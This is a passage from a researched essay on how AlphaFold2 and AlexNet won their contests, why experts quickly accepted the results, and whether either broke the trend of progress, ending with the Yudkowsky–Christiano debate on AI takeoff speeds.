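Here *d*<sub>ki</sub> is the distance between the predicted and true positions of atom *i* when piece *k* is aligned, and *d*<sub>max</sub> is a cap that stops distant atoms from dominating. The measure also distinguishes a protein from its mirror image, which a table of distances cannot do, because reflection leaves every distance unchanged.

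Backpropagation runs from this final error through both parts, so the whole network is trained together. AlQuraishi, who had earlier published his own end-to-end method, ranked this the second most important change, after the use of raw alignments, though DeepMind had released few details when he wrote.

### Recycling and confidence scores

AlphaFold2 feeds its results back into the same network and runs it again, which Jumper and colleagues call recycling. To see how the predicted structure changed along the way, they trained a separate structure module for each of the 48 blocks, which over four passes gave 192 intermediate structures per protein. For LmrP, a bacterial transporter, the network reached the right shape within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes Covid-19, it rearranged the structure repeatedly and needed nearly all of the blocks.

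AlphaFold2 also estimates its own accuracy. It gives each amino acid a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, that predicts how well the local distances around that amino acid will match experiment. On 10,795 protein chains newer than its training data, the predicted and actual scores had a correlation of 0.76 and were nearly equal on average.

The team used pLDDT to rank the outputs of five separately trained networks, because CASP accepts up to five predictions per target. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that the top-ranked predictions had a mean GDT_TS of 88.0, compared with 87.3 for all five. Perfect ranking would have given 88.8. The gain was small mainly because the five predictions were usually about equally good.

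### Training data and computing

The networks learned from structures that the PDB had released by 30 April 2018, two years before the contest began. DeepMind gave the number as about 170,000, but this was roughly the size of the whole archive in 2020, so the training set was probably somewhat smaller. Many PDB entries are near-duplicates, so the program sampled large groups of similar proteins less often.

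This was far less labelled data than the 1.2 million photographs AlexNet had. To get more, the team trained a first network and used it to predict the structures of about 350,000 proteins that had known sequences but no known structures. They kept the high-confidence predictions, then trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75 per cent of its examples from these predictions and 25 per cent from the PDB.

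The second network could learn from the first network's guesses because it had a harder task. It received only part of each alignment and a short stretch of each protein, so it had to predict the same structure from less evidence. The program also hid or changed random entries in the alignments and trained the network to restore them. This taught the network how positions vary together without a human choosing the statistic.

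The main training run used 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips, which are designed for neural networks. It took about a week, and fine-tuning on longer stretches of protein took another four days. DeepMind compared the hardware to 100 to 200 GPUs and called the computing "relatively modest" by the standards of large models in 2020. AlexNet had used two GPUs for less than a week.

### Which parts mattered

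Jumper and colleagues tested the design by removing or replacing components, then comparing each altered version with the average of three unaltered ones. They used 87 CASP14 domains and 2,261 newer PDB chains with little help from templates. They concluded that many different mechanisms contributed to the accuracy. In separate tests, they also changed the databases and the way they ran the finished system. Their main findings were:

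| Change | Effect on accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Training on PDB structures alone | Still high, but considerably lower |
| Leaving out recycling | Markedly lower |
| Using only one of the two kinds of triangle update | Still high, but lower than with both |
| Skipping the final physics program | No loss in GDT_TS |
| Running each network once instead of averaging over several random samples of the alignment | Little or no loss |
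| Searching without the team's own sequence database | 0.4 points of GDT lower |
| Searching without MGnify, a database of sequences from environmental samples | 0.7 points lower |
| Searching without either database | 6.1 points lower |

The average drop was 6.1 points, but accuracy barely changed for most proteins and fell by more than 20 points for a few. Both databases include sequences from microbes that nobody has grown in a laboratory, and for some protein families they supply most of the known relatives. On newer PDB structures, accuracy fell sharply when the alignment had fewer than about 30 sequences, while going beyond 100 brought little gain. Jumper and colleagues suspect that the network needs the alignment to find the rough shape, but can then refine the details largely without it.

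That would explain how AlphaFold2 could be so accurate without templates. But it still depended on related proteins, using their sequences instead of their structures, and two decades of cheap DNA sequencing contributed a great deal to its success.

### Help from the team during the contest

DeepMind entered the category that allows human intervention. Almost all of its predictions came straight from the automated system, but the team intervened substantially on three targets.

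One protein was an RNA polymerase, an enzyme that copies genes, with 2,180 amino acids. The network had trained on stretches of 256 amino acids, and parts of the long chain came out unfolded. The team predicted the enzyme's domains separately and used some of the results as artificial templates for the whole. One domain's GDT_TS rose from 16.6, when it was first predicted separately, to 83.3. The team then fine-tuned the network on stretches of 384 amino acids, and it scored 82.3 on the same domain without help.

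LmrP, the transporter, switches between a shape that opens towards the inside of the cell and one that opens outwards. The first five predictions all showed nearly the same shape, even when the team supplied templates of the other one. The alignment of 5,702 sequences apparently outweighed the templates. The team cut it to 30 sequences and got the other shape, and that prediction was the closest match to the experiment from any group. For ORF8, the original search had found only 19 sequences. The team added five more and tried an experimental version of the network that could propose several structures. The submitted model reached a GDT_TS of 87.

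Together, these interventions raised the average score by 1.14 points over the automated system as it stood when each target came out, but by only 0.01 over the improved system at the end of the contest. So human help made little difference to the result, although the contest led to some of the system's improvements.

### The scores

AlphaFold2's predictions had a GDT_TS above 70 for 87 of the 92 domains in the team's count, and above 90 for 58 of them. AlQuraishi counted AlphaFold2 as the best entry on 88 of 97 targets, and it made no prediction for a few of the other nine. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found only four targets on which another group scored higher.

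AlphaFold2's median backbone error was 0.96 Å, against 2.8 Å for the next best group. Both figures leave out the worst-fitting 5 per cent of each protein, which is why AlphaFold2's is lower than the error of about 1.6 Å that DeepMind announced in 2020. With side chains included, the medians were 1.5 Å for AlphaFold2 and 3.5 Å for the next best group.

CASP calculates the z-scores for its ranking separately for each target:

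z = (prediction's score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation measures how spread out the entries' scores are. If the scores for a target average 50 with a standard deviation of 15, a prediction that scores 90 has a z-score of 40 ÷ 15, or about 2.7. Assessors often count any z-score below −2 as −2 so that a few failures do not drag down a group's total too much, as *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* explains.

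AlphaFold2's z-scores added up to 244.0, an average of 2.65 per domain. The runner-up, David Baker's group, had 92.1, an average of 1.00. (Jumper and colleagues give 90.8 for the runner-up in their paper on the contest.) In 2018 the first AlphaFold's total on free-modelling targets was 52.8, and the next group's was 36.6. The winner's total was therefore 1.4 times the runner-up's in 2018 and 2.6 times in 2020, though the two rounds' totals cover different sets of targets. A z-score measures only the distance from competitors, so the GDT_TS values are better evidence of how accurate the structures were.

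AlphaFold2's lead was widest on the hardest targets, as Lupas, Pereira and Hartmann (2020) showed in *High Accuracy Assessment in CASP14*, their slides for the results conference. On those targets it usually scored above 80, while the next best predictions scored below 60. On one target, the next best group scored about 20, no better than a random guess, while AlphaFold2 scored almost 90.

### The targets on which it did worst

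AlphaFold2 scored below 70 on five targets. Three were parts of larger protein complexes, and the other two had reference structures from NMR.

One of the three, which scored 50.5, was a protein from the flagellum, the rotating tail that some bacteria use to swim. Dozens of copies of this protein fit together in the flagellum (52 according to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, 78 according to Jumper and colleagues), and part of each copy fits into its neighbour's fold. AlphaFold2 predicted a long sheet in the structure but attached it at the wrong angle and with the wrong curl. CASP had not told entrants how the copies fit together, and AlphaFold2 predicted only single chains, so it had no direct information about the neighbours that hold the sheet in place. Kryshtafovych and colleagues argue that this was not really a computational failure. That seems generous, since a biologist would want the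 shape the protein has in the flagellum, but they do identify the missing information.

For the NMR targets, the reference structures themselves were in doubt. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) re-examined the underlying measurements in *Assessment of Prediction Methods for Protein Structures Determined by NMR in CASP14*. For a target called T1029, the best prediction from any group had a GDT_TS of only 47 against the reference structure. Yet AlphaFold2's model fitted the NMR measurements better than the reference structure did. When the researchers reanalysed the data, they obtained a new structure that matched AlphaFold2's model with a GDT_TS of 89.

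They had used the model to guide the reanalysis, so the score of 89 is not an independent test. But *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* reports that the revised structure also did better on other quality measures, including one based on how parts of the molecule line up in solution. The original score of 47 was therefore probably due more to an error in the experiment than to one in the prediction.

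The other NMR target, T1027, moves a great deal in solution and has no single fixed shape. AlphaFold2 scored poorly on it partly because one structure can't represent a protein that has many. The structure it predicted may be a shape the protein takes only some of the time, but it also fitted the measurements less well than the reference structure did.

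## Why did experts accept the two results so quickly?

In the prologue to the 2017 reprint of their AlexNet paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that a leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators around 2012 because it used neural networks. The objection, they say, was that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Most vision researchers believed that people had to design such systems by hand, and that a network would never learn to recognise objects in natural photographs from labelled examples alone. AlexNet's creators are not neutral witnesses, but the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson also remembers "a lot of stigma around deep learning", the use of neural networks with many layers, in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2023).

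Krizhevsky and colleagues write that the vision community switched to deep networks within a year or two of AlexNet's win. Protein researchers accepted AlphaFold2's result within days. At the CASP14 conference, which opened on 30 November 2020, the organisers declared the structure prediction problem solved for single protein chains. People argued over the word "solved", but AlQuraishi writes in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that most attendees seemed to agree. He also noticed that the researchers whose own work AlphaFold2 had made partly obsolete were the most united about its importance.

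Other contest winners also had strong evidence but did not win over their fields. The closest comparison is a group that had been winning image contests with neural networks for more than a year before AlexNet.

### The neural networks that won in 2011

Dan Cireşan, Ueli Meier, Jürgen Schmidhuber and their team at IDSIA, a Swiss research institute, trained deep convolutional networks on GPUs. The networks won four image contests between May 2011 and September 2012. Schmidhuber (*2011*, 2021) lists the tasks as reading handwritten Chinese, recognising traffic signs, splitting an image into regions and finding dividing cells in pictures of breast cancer tissue.

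*Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) is the organisers' account of the traffic-sign contest. They cut the pictures from about ten hours of video filmed while driving in Germany. More than 20 teams entered an online round, and the final took place at a conference, partly to prevent cheating. To measure human performance, the organisers divided the 12,630 test images among 32 volunteers, about 400 each. According to Schmidhuber, the volunteers got 1.16 per cent of the signs wrong on average, compared with 0.56 per cent for his team's network and 1.69 per cent for a network from LeCun's team. The best method without a neural network got 3.86 per cent wrong, nearly seven times the winner's rate.

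In February 2012, *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, by Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, reported that their networks could match people at reading digits and traffic signs, and that traditional methods could not. Their team at IDSIA had also won contests run by outside judges, with secret test sets known only to the organisers, according to Schmidhuber's *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* (2013). The team had a large relative lead over its competitors and had even beaten human beings.

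Yet *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2020) points out that these wins had much less effect on the discipline. It quotes Matthew Zeiler, a winner of the 2013 ImageNet contest, who remembered very promising results in speech recognition shortly before AlexNet that didn't "take off publicly" in the same way.

The contests themselves were quite different:

| | Traffic signs, 2011 | ILSVRC, 2012 |
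| --- | --- | --- |
| Categories | 43 | 1,000 |
| Images | 51,840 | About 1.43 million |
| Source | Video from German roads | Photographs from the web |
| Previous yearly contests | None | Two |
| Winner's error | 0.56% | 15.3% (top-5) |
| Best error without a neural network | 3.86% | 26.2% (top-5) |

Stallkamp and colleagues built their dataset because earlier researchers had tested sign recognition on private collections, so nobody could compare the results. The new dataset was useful, but because it was new, no one had spent years failing at it. Signs are also designed to be easy to tell apart. A sceptic could see success on signs and handwriting as more of what neural networks already did, such as reading cheques for banks.

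The earlier wins may still have helped AlexNet. Schmidhuber says that his team's talk at a major vision conference in July 2012 spread the word, and that companies had been very interested since 2011. He has a stake in this account, since he has long argued that his group deserves more credit. But a run of wins by similar networks plausibly made the ImageNet result look less like a fluke.

### A test that the sceptics had chosen

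Jitendra Malik, a vision researcher and prominent sceptic of neural networks, had suggested ImageNet as a test of them before anyone knew AlexNet's result. In 2011 Hinton asked him what it would take to convince him. Malik first suggested the PASCAL VOC contest, but Hinton thought its dataset was too small, so Malik suggested ImageNet.

ImageNet was not yet well established. For its first two years, ILSVRC ran alongside PASCAL VOC as a "taster" competition. Jia Deng, who led the paper that introduced ImageNet, told an interviewer that people had asked why anyone would attempt thousands of objects when programs couldn't even do one well. But by 2012, strong groups using hand-designed features had made serious attempts at ILSVRC for two years, so vision researchers knew how hard it was to get below 26 per cent. Wilson thinks minds began to change only because the results were impressive and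 came from a test that most of the field knew well, and that without such benchmarks the change might have taken many more years. Nobody can test that claim directly, but the muted response to the 2011 wins fits it.

ImageNet's variety also mattered. Sutskever later said it was clear to him that a really good result on ImageNet would mean that you could solve image recognition. This was a hope, and Dotan and Milli cite a 2019 paper which pointed out that no one had tested the general idea systematically. Krizhevsky and colleagues did have some evidence that their lead extended beyond the contest's 1,000 categories. On an older release of ImageNet with 10,184 categories, their network had a top-5 error of 40.9 per cent, against 60.9 per cent for the best published result, a lead about twice as large as in the contest.

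Protein researchers had used their test for much longer. Lupas and colleagues describe how, in the early 1990s, researchers reported rapid progress that did not hold up in real applications. Some of the successes may have been "postdiction", in which people predicted structures they already knew. The field set up CASP in response. By 2020 researchers had used GDT_TS for more than twenty years and could tell roughly what any score meant.

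When AlQuraishi heard that DeepMind was about to declare the problem solved, he assumed that it had reached a median score of about 80, which would already have impressed him. A few days later he learned that the figure was 92.4. Two years earlier he had expected scores above 90 for most targets only in the late 2020s, so he didn't need anyone to explain why the result was remarkable.

### What a large margin rules out

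Both wins were wide, which made luck or a test that happened to suit one entrant a less likely explanation. AlexNet's lead of about ten points was several times the gap between the second-placed and fifth-placed teams. In CASP, the leading groups usually scored close together. AlQuraishi's plot of the second-best against the third-best method in 2020 showed those two close together again, but AlphaFold2 was far ahead of both.

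AlQuraishi had two worries about this lead, and the conference data resolved both. The first was that the 2020 targets might have been easy. According to the Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *CASP14* (2020), a doctoral student's report from the conference, the assessors compared the last four rounds by how much of each target the known structures covered and how similar the sequences were. The 2020 round had the hardest free-modelling targets of the four. Easy targets would also have raised everyone's scores, not just AlphaFold2's. The second worry was that an impressive median could hide many bad predictions, but only five scored below 70.

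AlphaFold2's rivals were less independent of one another than they appear in the rankings. For one hard target, 12 of the 20 highest-ranked groups submitted a structure from the same public prediction server, run by the Chinese company Tencent, in some cases with small adjustments. Some of the similarity in their scores therefore came from copying. This doesn't weaken AlphaFold2's result, but the spread among its rivals is a poor guide to how much scores would vary between independent methods.

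There is one explanation that a huge margin makes more likely, which is cheating.

### The story of target T1100

CASP's assessors see only a number for each group, and in the summer of 2020 they knew AlphaFold2 as group 427.

Some of the researchers who had supplied targets were uneasy about AlphaFold2's predictions. Cedric Govaerts had worked for about ten years on the structure of a membrane transporter. The best model, from group 427, came in two halves, and each matched his structure to within 0.7 Å. He and his colleagues suspected fraud, because they had sent their coordinates over the internet several times. The organisers told them that the group had done equally well on other targets. That was only partly reassuring, since someone with access to one laboratory's files might have had access to others. Mark van Raaij, another crystallographer who had supplied a target, replied to Govaerts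 on a mailing list that he had wondered, more as a joke, whether the AlphaFold2 team could see structure files sent through Gmail, which belongs to the same parent company (van Raaij, 2020). But a leak large enough to explain the results would have been difficult. *Target highlights in CASP14* counts 39 laboratories in 15 countries that offered targets, and eight of the targets had no structure in time.

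In August 2020, the organisers and assessors discussed the predictions at an online meeting. Nick Grishin, an assessor, said that either the group was close to solving the folding problem "or they cheated somehow". Andrei Lupas and his colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Developmental Biology in Tübingen, who were also assessors, saw a way to find out. They had X-ray measurements of a membrane receptor from *Archaeoglobus fulgidus*, one of the single-celled organisms called archaea, but had failed for almost a decade to work out the receptor's structure from them.

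Their difficulty was the phase problem. A detector records the strength of each scattered X-ray but not its phase, which is where its peaks fall relative to those of the other rays. Calculating the positions of the atoms requires both. A common solution, molecular replacement, takes the phases from a model of the protein. A program tries the model in different positions and orientations in the crystal until the X-ray pattern it would produce resembles the measured one. The program then combines the model's phases with the measured strengths to produce a first picture of the structure, which the researchers refine. If the model is too different from the real structure, no position fits well enough and the method fails.

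So Lupas and colleagues entered the receptor in CASP as target T1100. Because nobody knew its structure, nobody could leak it, but the researchers could still check predictions against the measurements.

With AlphaFold2's models, the team readily solved the structure it had failed to solve for years, and the first fit took about half an hour. The other groups' models had the right overall shape but too many local errors to be good starting points. Compared with the finished structure, AlphaFold2's model had a GDT_TS of about 80 and the next best ones about 55. Borrowed phases can bias a structure towards the model they came from, but a score of 80 leaves plenty of differences, so the measurements had evidently corrected the model as well as confirmed it. The model was accurate enough to solve the structure even though its score was well short of the 90 that CASP's organisers treat as comparable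 to experiment.

DeepMind's models also helped with targets other than T1100. The Oxford report describes a membrane protein called FoxB, whose structure Henning Tidow's group had tried to solve for about two years by several methods. With DeepMind's model, the group solved it in hours. Another laboratory, led by Osnat Herzberg, already had a structure and found that AlphaFold2's prediction differed from it in the shape of the chain at one amino acid. The researchers rechecked their data and found that their own structure was wrong at that point. In all, researchers solved the structures of five CASP14 targets with the help of models from the contest.

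These cases seem to be the strongest single reason for believing the result. They did not depend on CASP's scoring, and the people who benefited had good reason to notice a bad model. AlexNet had no comparable evidence in the autumn of 2012, but it also faced a different kind of doubt. Judging by the published accounts, vision researchers doubted that neural networks were worth pursuing, but no one seems to have doubted that SuperVision's score was real.

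### Acceptance came before the method

When the organisers declared success, nobody outside DeepMind could have rebuilt AlphaFold2. CASP requires entrants to disclose enough for others to re-create their methods, and many attendees felt that DeepMind had not yet done so. AlQuraishi wrote that its presentation "barely resembled a methods talk" and fell short of the standards of academic communication. He contrasted it with 2018, when two talks on the first AlphaFold gave many groups enough detail to reproduce its results right away.

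The Oxford report agrees that there was too little information to attempt a similar model. Just over a third of the questions in the conference's online chat were about whether DeepMind would release its code. John Jumper, who led the project, answered that the company was having internal discussions. Some attendees feared that it would keep the program private and sell access. Experience with the first AlphaFold was not entirely encouraging either. DeepMind had published that method with code, but the release lacked the part that prepared the network's inputs. The student and several colleagues had tried to fill the gap and got no meaningful results. (This is compatible with AlQuraishi's account, because other groups could build their own networks on the same idea without running DeepMind's.)

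People believed the scores despite these complaints, and they were right to, because a blind test checks predictions regardless of what produced them. But the test could not show whether AlphaFold2 would work as well when other people ran it on their own proteins, or how much computing they would need.

In June 2021, David Baker's group at the University of Washington, the runner-up at CASP14, released a draft paper on RoseTTAFold, a network inspired by what DeepMind had disclosed at the conference. RoseTTAFold approached AlphaFold2's accuracy and did much better than the group's own CASP14 entry. It showed that another group could make the main ideas work with far less computing, although it did not reproduce AlphaFold2 exactly. On 15 July, DeepMind published its full method and code, and a journal published the RoseTTAFold paper the same day.

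Researchers could then repeat the T1100 test for themselves. *Crystal structure of the monocupin ring-cleaving dioxygenase 5-nitrosalicylate 1,2-dioxygenase from Bradyrhizobium sp* describes a bacterial enzyme whose structure a team had failed to solve using models based on related proteins. Solving it with an AlphaFold2 model was fairly straightforward. The same paper reports that McCoy and colleagues used AlphaFold2's CASP14 predictions for 34 targets in the same way and solved 31 of the structures.

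Other researchers got AlexNet's method almost immediately. The team presented it at a workshop within two weeks of the contest, published the paper in December 2012 and made its GPU code public. This early access probably changed what people worked on more than what they believed. A vision researcher who accepted the score in October could start from working code instead of learning GPU programming first. Reproduction of AlphaFold2 came more than seven months after most of the field had accepted the result, so it can only have confirmed it.

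### Whose standards did the tests apply?

In John Moult's view, DeepMind chose protein structure because it could show in "a clean way", both to the world and to itself, whether it had succeeded. He told Randolph this in August 2026, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*. If he is right, the speed of acceptance reflects the choice of problem as well as the size of the advance. An equally large advance on a problem with no hidden answers and no agreed score might have taken years to convince anyone.

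Dotan and Milli go further and question whether any contest can settle which method is better. They argue that when researchers commit to a family of methods, such as neural networks or support vector machines, they also adopt views about which problems matter and what resources a method may reasonably use. They borrow an example from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. Newton's early theory of light concentrated on refraction and Huygens's on interference, so anyone who treats refraction experiments as decisive has already favoured Newton.

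Dotan and Milli argue that ImageNet worked in a similar way. It supplied over a million labelled images and scored teams only on accuracy, regardless of how much computing they used. Neural networks do best under those conditions, while other methods can often do better with less data. AlexNet's win therefore shows that neural networks are better only if we already accept those conditions as the right way to judge methods. Dotan and Milli add that the conditions carry social values. Expensive hardware favours rich companies, large computations use a lot of energy, and large-scale data collection can conflict with privacy.

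The rejected LeCun paper supports part of this. A lower error rate would not have satisfied reviewers who wanted insight into the design of vision systems, and AlexNet did not provide that insight. People with that standard had to start giving accuracy more weight to accept its result.

The history of ImageNet counts against Dotan and Milli's argument if it means that a benchmark persuades only people who already favour the winning method. Malik doubted neural networks and proposed the test anyway. The teams that lost in 2012 had entered by choice, and hand-designed methods had won the first two rounds on the same kind of data. The conditions didn't decide the winner in advance either, since AlexNet's forerunner, without dropout, had done worse than the best hand-designed system. Dotan and Milli's more modest claim, that a win persuades people who accept the test's standards, is better supported.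 In 2012 that included most of the field, because vision researchers of every school wanted programs that could recognise objects in ordinary photographs.

CASP's standards also didn't account for the cost of computing. The Baker group and another leading team, Yang Zhang's, told the conference that they had trained their networks on about four GPUs for a couple of weeks. DeepMind had used the equivalent of 100 to 200. The Oxford report estimates that repeating DeepMind's final training run on rented machines would have cost between $25,000 and $200,000, and that the whole project probably used several million dollars' worth of computing. A contest that accounted for cost would have shown a smaller lead, though nobody knows how much smaller. The student worried about what this meant for university research, much as Dotan and Milli later would, but still called the breakthrough undeniable.

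Dotan and Milli's argument is weakest for T1100. Lupas and his colleagues had wanted the structure of their receptor for almost ten years before AlphaFold2 existed. A crystallographer could see that the model had worked without accepting GDT_TS as the right measure or having any opinion about neural networks.

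## Were the two results breaks in the trend?

Experts can accept a result quickly even if it only continues earlier progress, so their reaction doesn't settle whether AlexNet or AlphaFold2 broke a trend. The answer also depends on whether the trend is in contest scores, practical usefulness, or researchers' beliefs about what is possible. Scores can jump while programs remain too inaccurate for any practical job, and a small gain in score can make a program useful for the first time. Researchers' beliefs can change suddenly with or without a large change in scores or usefulness.

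### How to measure a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) has a method for scores. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, wanted to know how often technologies leap ahead of their past trends, as a guide to whether AI might. It expresses a jump, or discontinuity, as the number of years by which progress arrived early:

discontinuity = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier progress per year − years since the last value

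Suppose a measure had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. A new invention now takes it to 800. At the earlier rate, that gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

AI Impacts counts only jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, and it calls a jump large if it equals at least 100 years. Nuclear weapons produced a jump of about 7,000 years in the energy released per unit weight of explosive. The ratings of the best chess programs had no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018. Of the 38 trends the group examined, 20 had at least one jump of more than ten years, but the group had picked trends that looked likely to contain such jumps.

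Whether a result counts as a break in the trend can depend on the measure. Penicillin, for example, was a new kind of treatment, but it did not produce a jump of more than ten years in the trend for US syphilis deaths.

### AlexNet: about three to ten years

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* applies the method to the winning top-5 errors of 28.2 per cent in 2010 and 25.8 in 2011, and to AlexNet's 16.4 in 2012. (AlexNet's winning entry, which used extra training images, had an error of 15.3.) The error fell by 2.4 points in the first year and 9.4 in the second. The second year therefore brought 9.4 ÷ 2.4 = 3.9 years of progress at the first year's rate, 2.9 more than expected.

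That calculation treats every percentage point as equally hard to gain. Cutting the error from 50 per cent to 49 is surely easier than cutting it from 2 per cent to 1, so AI Impacts prefers two other measures. The first is the logarithm of the error, which counts equal proportional cuts as equal progress. The second is the reciprocal, 1 ÷ error, which is the number of images a system handles per mistake. It rose from 3.5 to 3.9 and then to 6.1. The last column below repeats the calculation with 15.3 per cent.

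| Measure | Gain, 2010–2011 | Gain, 2011–2012 | Extra years at 16.4% | Extra years at 15.3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Logarithm of error (base 2) | 0.128 | 0.654 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| Images per mistake | 0.33 | 2.22 | 5.7 | 7.1 |

AI Impacts rounds its results to 3, 4 and 6 years and concludes that AlexNet was not a discontinuity of more than ten years. I don't put much weight on that conclusion, and neither does the group, which calls the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous".

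The estimate of past progress depends on a single year-on-year change, because there are only two earlier results. If the 2011 winner's error had been 26.8 per cent instead of 25.8, the three estimates of extra years at 16.4 per cent would be 6.4, 8.6 and 11.8, the last of which would pass the ten-year mark. A one-point shift is plausible because the contest's categories changed from year to year.

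The older methods also seem to have been nearing their limits. The runner-up in 2012 had an error of 26.2 per cent, slightly worse than the 2011 winner's. From 2010 to 2012, the best hand-designed systems improved by only about one point a year. At that rate, AlexNet's lead of 9.8 points equalled almost ten years of progress. This estimate uses a result from 2012, which the standard method would not, and the dog breeds added that year may have made the test harder. But it is a more direct guide to where the contest would have stood without AlexNet.

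### AlphaFold2: the answer depends on the baseline

CASP has a much longer record. On free-modelling targets, the best group's median GDT_TS was about 40 in 2016, 58.9 in 2018 and 87.0 in 2020. The first gain was 18.9 points and the second was 28.1. At the 2016–2018 rate, the second gain would have taken 3.0 years instead of two, so AlphaFold2 delivered only one extra year of progress. But if we count the distance from a perfect score of 100 as error, the error was 60, then 41, then 13. Measuring progress by the logarithm of that error gives 4.1 extra years, and using its reciprocal gives 11.7.

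By the raw score, AlphaFold2 was barely ahead of schedule. But DeepMind's own first entry had set that schedule, and progress before it had been much slower. Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition* puts the best median over all targets at 47 in 1994 and around 60 in 2002, with little change until 2018. The first AlphaFold then reached 68.5 and AlphaFold2 92.4. The size of the last jump depends on which earlier period supplies the expected rate:

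| Period used for the earlier rate | Points per year | Extra years for AlphaFold2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016–2018 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| 1994–2002 | 1.6 | 13 |
| 1994–2018 | 0.9 | 25 |
| 2002–2016 | About 0 | No finite answer |

Accounts of the years just before 2018 also differ. Lupas and colleagues describe a standstill, but KDnuggets' *A Summary of DeepMind's Protein Folding Upset at CASP13* (2019) reports that the first AlphaFold roughly doubled the recent rate of progress, which implies that the field had been making some progress. A personal blog post, automatic-ally's *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13*, estimates the 2018 gain at 1.8 times the recent average and finds that the runner-up was about on trend. At that average rate, the first AlphaFold was 1.6 years ahead of the trend, and AlphaFold2 gained another 3.4 years.

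The targets also change every round. In their slides on the 2018 free-modelling results, Abriata and Dal Peraro warn that the category's definition may vary between years, though they judged the 2016 and 2018 targets roughly similar in difficulty. The 2020 targets were harder, so the raw scores probably understate that year's gain.

The rest of the field was also improving quickly, and the 2020 round would have been a good one even without AlphaFold2. *High-accuracy protein structure prediction in CASP14* (Pereira, Simpkin and colleagues, 2021) found that the second-best method of 2020 did better than the best of 2018. Kryshtafovych and colleagues reported that even the automatic servers, none of which were DeepMind's, had roughly caught up with the best 2018 results.

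Another baseline is AlQuraishi's 2018 forecast that the median backbone error would be about 4 Å by 2022. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* he notes that the runner-up's results were about in line with this. He had thought that accuracy like AlphaFold2's might require simulating the physics of the atoms, and by his reckoning it came almost ten years early. This is one expert's recollection, but his expectations were based on far more knowledge of the problem than a straight line through three scores is.

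He also considered AlexNet "incremental" by comparison, and wrote that AlphaFold2 was more like reaching the ImageNet accuracy of 2020 in 2012. In the calculations, both results were anywhere from a few years to ten or more years early, so the difference is less clear than he suggested. His comparison is more convincing as a description of the accuracy the two systems reached. AlexNet still got about one photograph in six wrong, while AlphaFold2 was close to the highest score the experimental data allowed.

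### Yudkowsky and Christiano on jumps

In September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who both study the risks of advanced AI, argued about whether progress comes in jumps. Yudkowsky expects AI to become overwhelmingly powerful with little warning. Christiano expects a more gradual change, in which the world economy doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one. The difference matters because a gradual change would give people time to test weaker systems and respond. They disagree in degree, since Christiano gives a fast change a probability of about one third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

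In the transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky grants that every invention has forerunners, but argues that a forerunner with most of the technology may have almost none of the effect. In a nuclear reactor, each generation of neutrons sets off the next. If each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, the reaction dies out, and if it produces 1.001, the reaction grows. Similarly, he says, the first AlphaFold foreshadowed the second, but only the second was good enough to start replacing other ways of determining structures. He adds that neither had much effect on the wider world, because regulation, not technology, determines how quickly new medicines arrive.

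In a second conversation, Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021), Christiano explains when he expects large jumps. If many people are working on a problem and making slow, steady progress, a large jump would surprise him. Many people will usually be working on a problem if it is worth a lot of money. He therefore expects large jumps mainly where few people are trying and little money is at stake. He places computer vision in 2014 somewhere in the middle of a scale from neglected to crowded, and expects the work that leads to world-changing AI to be far more crowded than any field on that scale.

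He also thinks progress can jump when a large laboratory takes over a problem from individuals or small teams. His example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, though he thinks even this jump was worth only a few years of progress.

### Did usefulness jump?

The best evidence for Yudkowsky's claim is target T1100, the receptor whose structure Lupas and his colleagues could solve with AlphaFold2's model but not with the next best ones. A model is either good enough for this or it isn't, so a steady rise in scores could suddenly change what crystallographers can do.

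But biologists need different levels of accuracy for different jobs. One who only wants to know a protein's overall fold needs a score of about 50. Kryshtafovych and colleagues point out that the best 2018 models had already passed this level for most targets, and they regard that as solving the problem "as classically defined". Usefulness therefore rose in at least two steps, and the first AlphaFold was part of the earlier one. Yudkowsky is right about the step that mattered most to crystallographers, but he understates how useful the first AlphaFold was.

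AlexNet's score has no obvious threshold of this kind. It isn't clear that reducing a program's errors from one photograph in four to one in six makes any new jobs possible. At first, AlexNet was useful to other researchers, who could build on its code.

### How crowded were the two fields?

AlexNet fits Christiano's view fairly well. The contest was in its third year, and three people with two gaming graphics cards won it using an approach that most vision researchers had dismissed. He would expect to find an improvement that needed few resources, and that everyone else had missed, in a small, unfashionable line of work.

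AlphaFold2 is a harder case. In 2020, Kryshtafovych and colleagues counted 97 groups with 215 methods at CASP, where researchers had been competing for 26 years. This looks like slow progress by many people, followed by a giant jump that should have surprised Christiano.

He could reply that counting groups exaggerates the effort. Hasnain's *AlphaFold @ CASP13* quotes AlQuraishi's 2018 estimate that the academic researchers probably numbered in the low hundreds. DeepMind also had far more computing power than they did and, by its own account, spent four years on the project. This resembles the AlphaGo exception. Governments had spent billions on the experiments that supplied the training data, but far less on prediction itself.

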